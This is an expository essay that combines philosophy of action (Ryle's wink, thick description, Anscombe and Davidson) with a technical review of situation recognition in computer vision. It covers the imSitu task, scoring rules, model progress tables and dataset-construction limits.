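# Limits of Situation Recognition in Computer Vision: Why Labelling Actions Misses What They Mean in Context

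## Action labels and the meaning of actions

Many computer vision systems identify what people are doing in images and video, usually by producing a label such as "waving" or "riding a bicycle". The label is often correct, but people who watch the same recording also notice whom the wave is for and whether it is friendly, and they may have a view on what prompted it or whether it was out of place. Researchers have tried to narrow this gap with tasks such as situation recognition, in which a system predicts the main activity in an image, its participants and the role each plays. How far such tasks can narrow the gap depends partly on engineering and partly on what an action is, a question philosophers had worked on well before action recognition systems existed.

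A woman at the edge of a street lifts her arm above her shoulder, palm open. She may be greeting a friend, hailing a taxi, voting in an open-air meeting, threatening someone or stretching a stiff shoulder. Her joints can follow the same path in all five cases.

### What the systems report

Object recognition names the things in an image. For the woman on the street, it outputs "person", "car" and "handbag", but not what she is doing. Action recognition assigns one or more labels from a fixed list to an image or video clip, so it may output "waving" or "raising arm", depending on the list. Human-object interaction detection locates a person and an object and links them with a verb, as in "person, hold, phone". It helps most with the raised arm when the hand holds an object that suggests why the arm is raised, such as a ballot card or a stick.

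Situation recognition gives still more detail. Its output for the same photograph might be the activity "hailing", with the woman as the agent, a taxi as the thing hailed and a street as the place. The system produces this by filling in a verb frame, which is a verb together with its semantic roles, the parts that participants play in the activity. A reader learns who did what to what, and where, but still doesn't learn whether the woman knows the driver or has just run out of a building in a panic.

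Most action recognition systems are classifiers. A classifier gives every label on its list a score for a given input, usually scaled so that the scores add up to one, and returns the label with the highest score. Researchers compare classifiers on a benchmark, a shared set of test items with agreed answers. Top-1 accuracy is the share of items on which the highest-scoring label matches the answer. Top-5 accuracy is the share on which the answer is among the five highest-scoring labels. The human baseline is people's score on the same test, which can be below 100 per cent because people disagree with each other and with the answer key. A video-language model instead takes video frames and text as input and produces text, so it has no fixed list of labels to choose from.

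The choice between top-1 and top-5 accuracy matters a lot for an ambiguous movement. Suppose a benchmark held equal numbers of clips of the five raised-arm actions, and a classifier detected only the lifted arm. It would always return the same five labels in the same order, so its top-5 accuracy on those clips would be 100 per cent and its top-1 accuracy 20 per cent, which is chance. A classifier can therefore have high top-5 accuracy without being able to tell a greeting from a threat, although real benchmarks mix many unlike actions and give less clear-cut results.

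### The twitch and the wink

The best-known argument that movement and action come apart began with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in two papers of the late 1960s about what thinking is. It owes its fame to an anthropologist. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, retold Ryle's example in order to explain what ethnographers do. Two boys rapidly contract the lids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch; the other is sending a conspiratorial signal to a friend. As movements the two are identical, and an observer who attended to the movements alone could not tell which was the wink, or whether either was. Yet the winker is communicating, and Geertz lists five things that make this so. He contracts his eyelid

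1. deliberately,
2. to someone in particular,
3. to convey a particular message,
4. according to a socially established code, and
5. without the rest of the company noticing.

Ryle then adds a third boy, who contracts his eyelid to parody the wink and amuse his friends. He is neither twitching nor winking, and his joke fails if they think he is doing either. He may also practise at home in front of a mirror because he is unsure of his talent, and then he is rehearsing. Geertz adds that the original winker may have been faking a wink to make outsiders believe in a conspiracy that did not exist, in which case the third boy was parodying a fake. A camera would record the same rapid eyelid contraction in all these cases.

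In Ryle's terms, "contracting his right eyelid" is a thin description because it reports only the observable movement. A thick description adds the intention, audience, convention and setting that determine what action the movement is.

The label "raising the right arm" fits a greeting, hailing a taxi, a vote and a stretch, but Geertz's conditions distinguish them quite well. A greeting meets the first four conditions but is usually not secret. Hailing a taxi is deliberate and follows a code, but it is addressed to any free taxi that comes along. A vote is addressed to the person counting. A stretch meets at most the first condition, deliberateness, and may not meet even that if it comes with a yawn.

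Müller (2011), in *Interaction and Resistance*, used the wink to argue that designers of computer systems could not go on treating their users as "just the data". On this view, an adequate description of what people do and why has to include their goals and intentions. The essay sets out this requirement but contains no experiment, so it does not show that any system meets it.

Ryle stipulates that the movements in the wink story are identical, and this premise is doubtful. Geertz himself allows that the parodist will wink laboriously and perhaps add a grimace, which a camera can record. Similarly, people who stretch tend to arch their backs and look at nothing in particular, whereas people who want a taxi look at the traffic. The argument therefore shows less than its reputation suggests. A movement may be good evidence of which action took place, but it does not settle the question. The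 observer in the story also sees only the movement, while a wider shot would include the winker's friend or the mirror used for rehearsal.

### One act under several descriptions

Ryle denied that a wink is an eyelid movement plus some further, inner event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* quotes his example of a statesman who signs a peace treaty. The statesman does much more than write the seven letters of his surname, but he does not do more *things*, because he ends the war by writing those letters.

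Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, describes Ryle's distinction between two kinds of verbs. Some verbs name something a person can do on its own. Others, which Ryle called adverbial, apply only when another verb describes what the person is doing. For example, an officer cannot order a soldier simply to obey, but has to name a specific action, such as lowering the arms. Once the soldier lowers them, the soldier has obeyed and has nothing further to do. Ryle contrasts this with welcoming an aunt while patting her dog, which is two actions.

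"Vote", "greet", "threaten" and "hail" are all adverbial in this sense. People can vote only by doing something else, such as raising an arm, marking a paper or pressing a button. This is a problem for the format of action labels, however accurate the classifier is. A classifier that returns one label per clip can return "raising arm" or "voting" but not both, although the woman votes by raising her arm. A classifier that can return several labels can give both, but it lists them side by side, just as it would for the aunt and the dog. Neither format can record that a person does one action by doing another.

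Elizabeth Anscombe had already found the same structure in intention. In *Intention* (1957) she describes a man moving his arm up and down on the handle of a pump. He is also pumping water, filling the cistern of a house and, because somebody has poisoned the source, poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe's test for intention is whether a certain kind of "Why?" applies, the kind that asks for the agent's reason. The man is moving his arm to pump, and he is pumping to fill the cistern. If he does not know about the poison, the question does not apply to "poisoning the household", so his act is not intentional under that description, even though the description is true. Because the same act can be intentional under some descriptions and unintentional under others, the question "was it intentional?" has no answer until somebody says which description is meant.

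The same applies to an arm raised at an auction. A visitor stretches, and the auctioneer mistakes the stretch for a bid. The visitor meant to raise an arm but did not mean to bid. Footage of the room may look exactly like footage of a genuine bid until the auctioneer points and the visitor protests. Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, which is why asking them is a natural way to find out, but a silent clip cannot include their answer. Testimony can also be unreliable, since a bidder who regrets a bid has a motive to claim it was only a stretch.

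Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The last description is true only because of someone the man has not seen and an effect he did not foresee. Many action labels also depend on later events. "Stopping a taxi" becomes true of the woman's gesture when a taxi stops, so a clip that ends a second earlier leaves out the event that would make the label correct.

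Davidson's main concern was the link between reasons and actions. Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not *for* that reason. The woman on the street may want a taxi and also have a stiff shoulder. Either could explain why she raised her arm, but the correct explanation is the reason she acted on. Davidson argued that such a reason is a cause of the action. A vision system could correctly list every motive that fits the scene and still have no basis for picking the one she acted on.

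### Is there a right answer?

Ryle and Geertz use "thick description" to mean different things, and the difference affects what a benchmark can measure. As Descombes reads them, Ryle's thick description is a thin one with adverbial information added, so it is still a description and is true or false. Geertz's ethnographer is always interpreting, and works more like a literary critic with a difficult text. Descombes objects that this account leaves little or no description, because it must be possible for the facts to show that a description is wrong.

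Geertz's evidence is a story an informant told him in 1968 about events in the Moroccan highlands in 1912. Robbers from a Berber tribe attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his guests. Under the traditional trade pact, which the French had officially abolished, Cohen was entitled to compensation. He went with a sheikh and some armed men, seized the robbers' flock, and negotiated a payment of five hundred sheep, which he picked out one by one and took home. The French did not believe his account. They took him for a spy working with the rebels, imprisoned him and kept the sheep.

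A film of the return journey would show a man driving sheep towards a fort. Cohen and the Berbers saw the sheep as payment of a debt, but the French officers saw them as evidence of treason. Geertz concludes that the three parties, Jewish, Berber and French, interpreted events within different frames, and that the clash between these frames was the event that needed describing.

For most everyday actions, Ryle's version looks sufficient. If everyone at a meeting accepts that raising a hand at the right moment is a vote, a system that labels it "stretching" is wrong. Even in the Cohen story some readings were plainly false, since he was not a spy. But the Moroccan case shows that giving each clip one agreed answer assumes that the people in the clip share a code. When they don't, a single-answer key records one party's reading as fact. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues,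 2025) gives the smaller example of a thumbs-up, which signals approval in Western cultures but which people in parts of the Middle East and Africa can take as contempt.

Using thin descriptions does not avoid the problem either. Descombes imagines an ethnographer who writes that the city contains a building taller than the others, guarded by armed men. This description is poorer in vocabulary than "the king's palace" but no more objective, and it is not what the ethnographer needs to explain how the society works.

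### What a bare label leaves out

These arguments imply that a label such as "raising arm" leaves five things unspecified. For each, the table gives two cases in which the arm goes up in much the same way but the action, or its status, differs.

| Left out | One case | Another case |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between people | A police officer orders a driver to stop | A neighbour greets a driver |
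| Order of events | A member votes, just after the chair calls for those in favour | A member asks to speak, a minute earlier |
| Intention | A visitor bids at an auction | A visitor stretches and the auctioneer sees a bid |
| Applicable norm | A pupil raises a hand before speaking in class | An adult does so at a family dinner |
| Community that reads the act | Onlookers take a raised thumb as approval | Onlookers take a raised thumb as an insult |

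Intention and the relation to an addressee are both on Geertz's list. His fifth condition, that the rest of the company should not notice, adds bystanders, who matter to many actions that are not aimed at them. The list leaves out the order of events, but the story includes it, since the third boy needs an earlier wink to parody and would otherwise just be pulling a face. Davidson's prowler example shows that what an action is can also depend on later events.

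A code determines what a movement *counts as*, while a social norm is a shared expectation about which behaviour is *appropriate* in a given situation. An adult who raises a hand at the dinner table follows the classroom code correctly, and everyone understands the request to speak, but the behaviour is strange in that setting. Descombes notes that a way of dressing, walking or covering one's head can be neutral in one place and a punishable offence in another, even though its physical description is the same. Both codes and norms vary between communities, so interpreting an action requires knowing which community's code and norms apply.

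Some of the five are easier to recover than others. A longer clip may show the order of events, and a wider shot may show who the arm movement is meant for. The community is rarely visible in a clip, so it has to be identified from another source, such as a record of where the filming took place or what the people said.

### Where the argument stops

The meaning of an action can still be visible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle spent much of *The Concept of Mind* (1949) attacking the idea that intentions are hidden episodes that onlookers can only guess at. People constantly ascribe motives to each other, are generally right, and settle disputes by pointing to what the person said and did and to the circumstances. Training also changes what a person can see. Looking at the same page, someone who cannot read sees a black mark, a child sees a word and an adult sees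 a misprint, though all three have good eyesight. Ryle doubted that the adult needs to infer anything. By the same reasoning, a committee secretary who looks up and sees nine votes need not first see nine arms and then conclude that they are votes.

This is a serious objection to citing the wink as proof that cameras cannot capture actions. If the evidence for an intention is public, a camera can record much of it, and testing can show whether a trained system is able to use it. The faked wink marks a limit, because the boy who fakes it is trying to give onlookers the same evidence as a real wink. If he does it well, nothing in the room exposes him, and an observer needs to know what he planned beforehand to tell the difference.

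Some relations between people may also be visible in a stronger sense. *The Perception of Relations* (Hafri and Firestone, 2021) reviews experiments on how people process relations such as containment, support, chasing and social interaction. It argues that much of this processing is fast and automatic, like seeing colour or shape, and that people perceive these relations in addition to the objects that stand in them. If that is right, the table's entry "relation between people" was too coarse, because it combined relations that may be visible, such as facing or pursuing someone, with relations that are not, such as being someone's landlord, sister or parole officer. The second kind often determines whether an action is a greeting or a threat.

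Müller gives another reason why watching is harder than taking part. Two people who approach each other in a narrow corridor have to work out who will pass on which side. On Müller's account, they do this largely through resistance, as each moves and learns the other's intention from how far the other gives way. A fixed camera cannot step to the left to see how someone responds, so it can record only what the people in front of it reveal to each other.

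Many labels are thick rather than thin. "Hailing a taxi" and "voting", for example, both include an intention and a convention. But a classifier lacks sufficient grounds for applying such labels, since it may have assigned "voting" on the basis of only an arm and a row of chairs. A thick label based on thin evidence can do more damage than a plain description such as "raising arm". *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) recounts what the researcher Kate Crawford found among the 2,833 subcategories for people in ImageNet, a dataset of more than 14 million labelled images that did much to launch modern computer vision. A photograph of a smiling woman in a bikini was labelled "slattern", and one of a young man drinking beer was labelled "alcoholic". Schmer-Galunder argues that categories which passed for neutral contain cultural and moral judgements. These two labels also imply a character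 and a history that no single photograph could support.

Words like these express what moral philosophers call "thick concepts", which combine evaluation with non-evaluative description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Bernard Williams introduced the term in 1985 and seems to have adapted it from Ryle's. "Threatening" is a plausible example from the list of raised arms. Someone who uses the word describes what the person is doing and, in most settings, criticizes them for it.

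Replacing labels with sentences does not by itself capture what an action means. Kommers and colleagues, who want language models to produce thick descriptions on a large scale, acknowledge that thin and thick are matters of degree, that not everything put into words is thick, and that a set of numbers can capture some context if it has enough variables. "A woman in a blue coat raises her right arm beside a road" is longer than "raising arm" but hardly any thicker. Their paper is a position statement, so their hope for language models remains untested there, but the distinction gives a usable test for a video-language model's output, which is whether the extra words address the five omissions or only add visible details such as the coat.

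A thin label is the right one for some purposes. Kommers and colleagues call gross domestic product a useful if incomplete measure, and the same is true of a count of arm raises in physiotherapy. When a patient recovering from a shoulder injury has to lift the arm above a certain height ten times, the therapist wants to know how often and how high it was lifted, and both are facts about the movement. The patient's mood and thoughts don't affect the count, so thick description would be wasted effort and an intrusion. Context can still matter, though. A patient who waves to a nurse halfway through the set may add one to the total, and if the patient stops at eight, the therapist will want to know whether the cause was pain, tiredness or a phone call.

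## How situation recognition assigns verbs and roles

An action label such as "pouring" leaves out who is pouring what, from where and into what. In *Situation Recognition*, Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi (2016) proposed a task that includes this information. Slides about the work by Yatskar and colleagues show why it matters with two photographs, one of a man pouring beer from a tap into a glass in a barroom and one of a man pouring beer from a glass into his mouth in a backyard. A list of objects plus an action label could be "man, beer, glass, pouring" for both. The researchers asked crowd workers whether the same thing was happening in the two pictures, and those who saw a difference pointed to the source and the destination.

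### The formal task

The task starts from a set of verbs V, a set of nouns N and a set of frames F. Each verb v has a frame f, and each frame has its own set of semantic roles, E_f. For every role e in that set the system has to supply one noun n_e, or the symbol ∅ if the value is unknown or does not apply. The roles and their nouns make up the realized frame

R_f = {(e, n_e) : e ∈ E_f}

and a situation is the pair S = (v, R_f). For a photograph of a man shearing a sheep, the correct output is

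S = (clipping, {(agent, man), (tool, shears), (item, wool), (source, sheep), (place, field)}).

A picture of a vet trimming a dog's claws in a consulting room gets the same verb and the same five roles, filled with "vet", "clipper", "claw", "dog" and "room". The frame shows how the two pictures are alike, even though they look almost completely different. It also shows how the beer photographs differ despite their visual similarity.

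| Role | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | man | man |
| Substance | beer | beer |
| Source | tap | glass |
| Destination | glass | mouth |
| Place | barroom | backyard |

The glass is the destination in one frame and the source in the other, a difference that an object detector does not record.

The frames come from FrameNet, a lexicon that linguists at Berkeley based on Charles Fillmore's idea that understanding a word means knowing the kind of scene it evokes. *FrameNet Semantic Role Classification by Analogy* (2026) explains that a frame's core roles appear in almost every sentence that uses it, while peripheral roles are optional and further roles cover details such as time and manner. In its example sentence, a man called Fenn declines an offer to buy "with a bemused wave of his hand". Fenn fills the role of speaker, the offer is the proposed action, and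 the wave is an event that happens at the same time. A photograph of the same moment would show a man moving his hand but not that he was refusing something, so a frame designed for sentences can require information that an image doesn't contain. Yatskar and colleagues therefore kept only the verbs and roles that their annotators judged recognizable in pictures.

### imSitu and its scoring

The imSitu dataset has 504 verbs and 126,102 images, with 200 to 400 images for each verb. Each verb has one to six roles, with an average of 3.55. The researchers searched for images on Google, and workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk removed those that did not show the activity. Three workers then filled in the roles for each remaining image, choosing from about 80,000 nouns in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Their independent judgments covered only the nouns, because the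 verb was already settled when they saw the image. The annotations contain 205,095 distinct situations, according to *About imSitu*, a page from AI2, the institute that hosts the dataset.

At least two of the three workers chose the same noun for 76.8 per cent of roles. This is high given how many nouns they could choose from, and much of the disagreement is harmless. For an image of someone reading, workers may give the place as a desk, an office or simply inside, and the place role accounts for over a quarter of the cases without a majority. Still, small disagreements add up over a frame. If they were independent across roles, at least two of the three workers would agree on every role in only about four images in ten. The paper gives no human baseline for whole frames, but a careful person would probably score well below 100 per cent.

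Researchers score the verb, the noun in each role, and the whole frame. The noun score, usually reported as "value", is the share of roles filled with a noun that any of the three annotators chose. The 2016 paper scores the whole frame in two ways. The lenient version requires each noun to match some annotator, while the strict version requires all the nouns to match the same annotator. If one annotator wrote "man" and "field" and another wrote "person" and "outdoors", an output of "man" and "outdoors" passes the lenient version but fails the strict one. The first model scored 14.2 per cent on the lenient version and 11.2 per cent on the strict one. Later papers report the lenient score, and all the whole-frame scores below are lenient ones.

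### Why a wrong verb spoils the frame

The verb determines which roles exist. A slide by Yatskar and colleagues shows the frame "giving", with a soldier as agent, a girl as recipient, a bag as item and "outside" as place. Next to it is the frame "detaining", with a soldier as agent, a man as victim and "outside" as place. The second frame appears to be a model's wrong answer for the same picture. "Detaining" has no role for the bag, and it labels the recipient a victim. The scoring rule counts every role as wrong when the verb is wrong, so the model gets no credit for correctly identifying the soldier and the setting.

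The rule is harsh but reasonable. A soldier detaining someone is doing something different from a soldier giving a gift, so it is partly a coincidence that the agent is "soldier" in both. The rule is much less reasonable when two verbs both fit. *Effectively Leveraging CLIP for Generating Situational Summaries of Images and Videos* (Verma, Roy and Fernando, 2024) shows a picture of a sale that is labelled "buying", although "selling" would fit as well. Such cases are common. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 4.74 fitting verbs per test image. To separate verb errors from role errors, researchers also report role scores with the correct verb supplied.

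### From random fields to language models

The 2016 system is a conditional random field, a statistical model that scores a complete answer by multiplying scores for its parts. For an image i, the probability of a situation is

p(S | i) ∝ ψ_v(v, i) × ∏ ψ_e(v, e, n_e, i)

where the product runs over all the roles in the frame. The first factor measures how well the verb fits the image, and each of the others measures how well a noun fits a role of that verb. A neural network that had already learned to classify photographs supplies the image features behind all the factors. Training raises the probability that the model gives to at least one of the three annotated frames.

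This model chose the right verb for 32.3 per cent of test images and had it among its top five for 58.9 per cent. It got the whole situation right 14.2 per cent of the time. For comparison, Yatskar and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier whose labels were the ten most frequent complete frames of each verb, 5,040 labels in all. Its verb accuracy was 26.8 per cent, but its whole-frame accuracy was 0.3 per cent. Such a classifier can't put a familiar noun into a new combination. Predicting verb and nouns together also improved object recognition, raising top-1 accuracy from 64.1 per cent for a separate object classifier to 72.7 per cent.

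One weakness of the formula is that each role contributes a separate factor. For a given image and verb, the choice of tool does not directly influence the choice of item, even though shears make wool more likely and claws less likely. Much of the work over the next few years went into connecting the roles. Mallya and Lazebnik's 2017 recurrent network predicts the nouns one at a time in a fixed order, so each choice can depend on earlier ones but not on later ones. In the same year, Li and colleagues used a graph network in which the verb and the roles are nodes that exchange information in every direction. Suhail and Sigal refined this in 2019 by letting the connections between roles vary with the context.

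None of these systems had to show where in the image the things it named were, so a model could answer "shears" just because men with sheep usually hold shears. To check for this, Pratt, Yatskar and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Situation Recognition*, collected 278,336 bounding boxes, rectangles that mark where a participant is, for the imSitu images and called the extended dataset SWiG. About 64 per cent of the filled roles have a box. The rest are places, which never get one, or things that are hidden or outside the picture. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the annotated box is at least half the total area the two cover.

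Pratt and colleagues' model predicts nouns and boxes in turn, and each prediction can draw on the ones before it. Location and meaning inform each other. In the SWiG images, for example, a rope tends to lie horizontally when somebody is dragging or pulling and vertically when somebody is hoisting or climbing. Predicting nouns and boxes jointly improved the box-based scores by a relative 8 to 32 per cent over running a situation model and an object detector separately. The joint model still got every noun and every box right in under 10 per cent of test images.

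Later systems used transformers, in which each element of the input can draw on every other element, weighted by relevance, so roles no longer need an order or a hand-built graph. CoFormer, which Cho and colleagues published in 2022, predicts the verb from a "glance" at the whole scene and uses a "gaze" to examine the participants, which also informs the choice of verb. It reached 44.7 per cent on verbs and 22.2 per cent on whole frames.

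The largest single jump in accuracy came from better image features. CLIP is a model trained on a huge set of captioned web images to place pictures and matching text close together in one numerical space. ClipSitu, the system of Verma and colleagues, leaves CLIP unchanged and trains small networks on top of it. One network, with a single hidden layer, predicts the verb from the CLIP features of the image. A transformer then uses each combination of verb and role as a query to find what fills that role in the patches of the image. The verb network has only 1.3 million parameters, and its accuracy depends heavily on the version of CLIP. On the development images it reached 46.7 per cent with a small version and 57.9 per cent with the largest. The improvement over CoFormer therefore comes more from what CLIP had learned from captions than from any new idea about roles.

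Two recent systems use language models. *Dynamic Scene Understanding from Vision-Language Representations* (Pruss, Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2025) treats the frame as a caption. Its language model takes features from a frozen image encoder and generates a line of text containing the verb, then each role and its noun, which a simple program converts back into a frame. *From Semantics, Scene to Instance-awareness* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a large model only during training. That model generates descriptions of each scene, and a second language model scores and corrects them. A small network learns from the results and then runs without either model.

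The table gives test-set scores in per cent. Verma and colleagues compiled the figures up to ClipSitu, and the last two rows come from the papers themselves.

| System | Year | Verb | Whole frame | Whole frame with the correct verb supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional random field | 2016 | 32.3 | 14.2 | 29.0 |
| Recurrent network | 2017 | 35.9 | 16.4 | 35.3 |
| Graph network | 2017 | 36.7 | 19.3 | 41.4 |
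| Graph network with variable connections | 2019 | 43.3 | 19.4 | 42.4 |
| Joint nouns and boxes | 2020 | 39.9 | 18.9 | 37.8 |
| CoFormer | 2022 | 44.7 | 22.2 | 41.9 |
| ClipSitu | 2024 | 58.1 | 29.6 | 45.3 |
| Cai and colleagues | 2025 | 58.9 | 31.2 | – |
| Pruss and colleagues | 2025 | 58.9 | 31.6 | – |

The last column shows that, with the correct verb supplied, whole-frame accuracy rose from 29.0 to 41.4 per cent within about a year and then gained only four points up to 2024. Verb accuracy rose by more than 20 points over that later period. Nearly all the progress on whole frames since 2017 has therefore come from picking the verb in the answer key, and little from working out who plays which role.

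The highest whole-frame score published as of December 2026 appears to be 31.6 per cent, which Pruss and colleagues reported in January 2025. They also have the best score for frames with every box right, 18.2 per cent. The best verb score, 59.3 per cent, comes from VILA, a vision-language model that Verma and colleagues fine-tuned on imSitu, but its whole-frame score was lower, at 26.4 per cent. Verma and colleagues also report single-role scores of around 95 per cent for such models, but these are not comparable with the other scores, because a single-role score cannot exceed verb accuracy if a wrong verb cancels its roles. No developer appears to have published an imSitu score for a frontier model of 2026. The whole-frame record is nearly two years old and comes from models several generations behind the current ones, so it does not establish the limit of what AI can do.

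Models without training on imSitu do far worse on frames than on verbs. *Seeing Beyond Classes* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to describe what each verb looks like and CLIP to compare the descriptions with the image. It locates and names the participants in a similar way. Its best results were 42.6 per cent on verbs, close to CoFormer, but only 2.9 per cent on whole frames. Verma and colleagues tested VILA without fine-tuning, giving it three worked examples, the correct verb and the list of roles. It named 67.3 per cent of single roles correctly but only 5.2 per cent of whole frames.

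Some of this gap is real error and some is a difference in vocabulary. Verma and colleagues found that VILA often produced a noun close in meaning to the annotators' noun, which exact matching counts as wrong. For example, "person" is marked wrong for "girl" if none of the three annotators wrote "person". *SHOE* (2026) instead gives partial credit in human-object interaction, by averaging the similarity of the verbs and of the objects. But word similarity is a poor guide to whether two descriptions fit the same event. "Touch a giraffe" earns 0.775 where the answer is "pet a giraffe", which seems fair, but "ride a motorcycle" earns 0.70 where the answer is "sit on a motorcycle", even though the motorcycle may be parked.

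### Rare combinations

A frame combines a verb with a noun for each role, so there are many possible frames. Nearly anything can fill the item role of "carrying", for example, and no dataset will contain every object that can be carried. Yatskar, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *Commonly Uncommon*, call this problem semantic sparsity. In 35 per cent of the development images, at least one role has a noun that appears in that role fewer than ten times in the training data. Models predict both the verb and the nouns less accurately on these images, so one unusual object can lead a model to get the whole frame wrong.

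In an example from the slides, the training set contains 35 images of a man feeding a baby milk from a bottle and seven of a girl feeding a horse a carrot by hand. A test image shows a woman feeding a horse milk from a bottle in a barn, a scene that does not appear in the training set. A person who has seen the first two kinds of scene easily understands the third, but a model that learns separate weights for each combination of verb, role and noun has no basis for recognising it.

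Verbs differ greatly in how varied the nouns in their roles are. Yatskar and colleagues repeatedly split the data in two and measured how often a noun that filled a role in one part never filled that role in the other. The rate was about 15 per cent for "putting", even with 400 images, and zero for "baptizing" with 200. More photographs will not remove this difference, because some activities happen in a few standard ways and others are open-ended.

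The sparsity paper tried two remedies. One was to give each noun a single representation shared by all roles, so that what the model learns about horses from "riding" can help with "feeding". The other was to turn pieces of annotated frames into search phrases, such as "man carrying baby", and collect about five million extra images from the web. Together they raised whole-frame accuracy on the development images only from 14.3 to 15.6 per cent. Pretraining on captions has since helped more, but it has not removed the problem. When Cai and colleagues withheld ten verbs from training, their model chose the right verb for 7.4 per cent of the images showing those verbs, compared with 28.3 per cent for the 20 rarest verbs in the training data and 42.0 per cent overall. Frequency also affects predictions in more harmful ways, for instance when an activity appears mostly with one gender.

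### Frames and scene graphs

Scene graphs, the main alternative format, list many objects in an image and link them in pairs, as in "man, holding, glass" and "beer, in, glass". A scene graph can cover everyone in a crowded picture, whereas imSitu allows one verb per image. But a pair holds only two participants, and "the man pours beer from the tap into the glass" has four. Annotators also tend to record what is easy to see. Pratt and colleagues report that in Visual Genome, the best-known scene-graph dataset, the ten most frequent relations all concern parts or positions and make up 66 per cent of the total. Many true relations are missing from its annotations, so a correct answer can lower a model's score.

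Pratt and colleagues partly overcame the limit of one verb per image. A variant of their model takes a box as an extra input and returns the situation involving whatever is inside it. Given boxes around different people in a classroom, it can return one frame in which a teacher teaches students and another in which the students work on a project. Linking frames that share participants begins to give a picture the structure of a story. However, the two classroom frames are linked only by the students who appear in both, and the output does not represent the project as the purpose of the teaching.

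### Linked events in video

VidSitu, which Sadhu and colleagues published in 2021, extends situation recognition to video. Each clip has up to five events, one for every two seconds, each with its own verb and roles. The survey *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025) describes two additions that still images don't allow. The annotations show when the same person or thing returns in a later event, and how events are related, including whether one caused another, made it possible or prompted it as a reaction.

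These relations recover some of what a bare label leaves out. Suppose a committee member raises an arm just after the chair calls for those in favour. A frame for the single image would record a woman raising an arm in a room. Linking the two events makes the raised arm a reaction to the chair's words, which is most of what an onlooker needs to recognise a vote. Such links are hard for a model to find, partly because, as *VidEvent* (2025) points out, video has no equivalent of words like "because" and "after", which signal how events relate in written text.

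Verma and colleagues compare video systems on how well they name participants when given the correct roles, but do not score causal relations. Their main measure, CIDEr, compares the wording of the generated text with a reference text. An early VidSitu system scored 46.0 and ClipSitu's video version 61.9. Fine-tuned video-language models did much better than ClipSitu on CIDEr averaged by verb, with a best score of 133.8 against 70.1, but slightly worse on CIDEr overall. Verma and colleagues attribute the lower result to the overall score itself, which heavily penalizes one differing noun in a long sentence. They may be right, but the field still has no agreed answer on which kind of model is ahead.

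ClipSitu's weakest result was on a measure of whether a system keeps track of the same participants through a clip. It scored 37.8, while the early system scored 50.9. Verma and colleagues suggest that it confuses people such as a driver and a passenger. This affects meaning because a system that loses track of who is who cannot distinguish retaliation from a second unprovoked attack, even if it labels both blows correctly.

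Grounding helps with video, as it did with images. *A Survey of Video Datasets for Grounded Event Understanding* (2024) describes how Khan and colleagues created grounded video situation recognition by adding bounding boxes for the roles in VidSitu. The system now has to find the driver in the video frames as well as write "driver". Khan and colleagues' model scored 68.5 on CIDEr with boxes around objects and 47.9 without them, a much larger difference than most architecture changes have produced.

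Newer datasets describe the links between events in more detail. VidEvent separates an event that directly leads to another from one that is a prerequisite, and *NEST* (2026) tests whether models can make the same distinction in long videos. For example, when a woman hails a taxi, her raised arm causes the driver to stop, while the taxi turning into her street only makes the stop possible. Both events come before the stop, so a system that recorded only the order of events could not distinguish the cause from the prerequisite.

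### One frame, two meanings

Consider again the frame in which a soldier gives a girl a bag, and imagine two photographs that fit it. In the first, the soldier is handing out food after a flood. In the second, the soldier has stopped the girl at a checkpoint, searched her school bag and is now handing it back. The correct output for both is

S = (giving, {(agent, soldier), (recipient, girl), (item, bag), (place, outside)}).

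Three annotators could agree on every noun in both photographs, and a model that produced this frame with perfect bounding boxes would get full marks on each. Yet the first girl is receiving help, while the second is getting her own property back from someone she could not refuse. If both said thank you, the first would be expressing gratitude and the second probably caution. The frame does not record who owned the bag a minute earlier, or what would have happened if the girl had walked on. Adding an "owner" role would not help much, because an annotator looking at the photograph could only enter ∅. A ten-second clip might include the search, and VidSitu's relations could then link it to the return of the bag. The clip would still not show whether the soldier had any right to search her, or whether she goes through this every morning on her way to school.

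## How label vocabularies and annotation limit what a system can learn

Some of the information missing from the checkpoint frame was lost when the dataset was built. Dataset builders decide which verbs to include, which pictures illustrate them and what annotators may write about each picture. A model trained only on that dataset cannot learn a distinction that these decisions removed.

### From 9,683 verbs to 504

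Yatskar and colleagues started imSitu with 9,683 candidate verbs, nearly 5,000 of them from FrameNet and the rest from a related lexicon. A small group of trusted annotators judged whether people could reliably recognise each verb in an image, and kept 1,053, or 10.9 per cent. Five computer science undergraduates then searched for three example pictures of each verb, and 580 verbs passed. The final dataset has 504. The other 76 seem to have been dropped because of cost, since the researchers stopped collecting pictures for any verb once it had cost more than $120.

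Verbs failed the first test for different reasons. "Presuming" was too abstract. "Thinking" was what the researchers called representational, meaning that an annotator could find a picture that suggested it, such as a man with his chin on his hand, but not one that literally showed it. "Blanching" was too technical for crowd workers, and "insufflating" was a word the annotators didn't know. Any cook can see that somebody is blanching beans, so the 10.9 per cent partly reflects the annotators' vocabulary and is a poor estimate of how much human action is visible. The later cuts reflect what Google could find. "Fanning" is easy to see, but only 1 per cent of its candidate images showed anyone fanning, which made it too expensive to include.

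The filter did not remove every verb that depends on intention or convention. Li, Tapaswi and colleagues list all 504 verbs in *Situation Recognition with Graph Neural Networks*, and they include "voting", "saluting", "reassuring" and "misbehaving". The list also has "winking", "imitating", which would fit Ryle's parodist, and "practicing", which would fit the boy at the mirror. "Twitching" and "blinking" are missing. A model trained on imSitu can therefore learn to output "winking" but has no label for the involuntary movement that Ryle contrasted with it. Of the five things the woman at the edge of the street might be doing, only voting and stretching have their own verbs.

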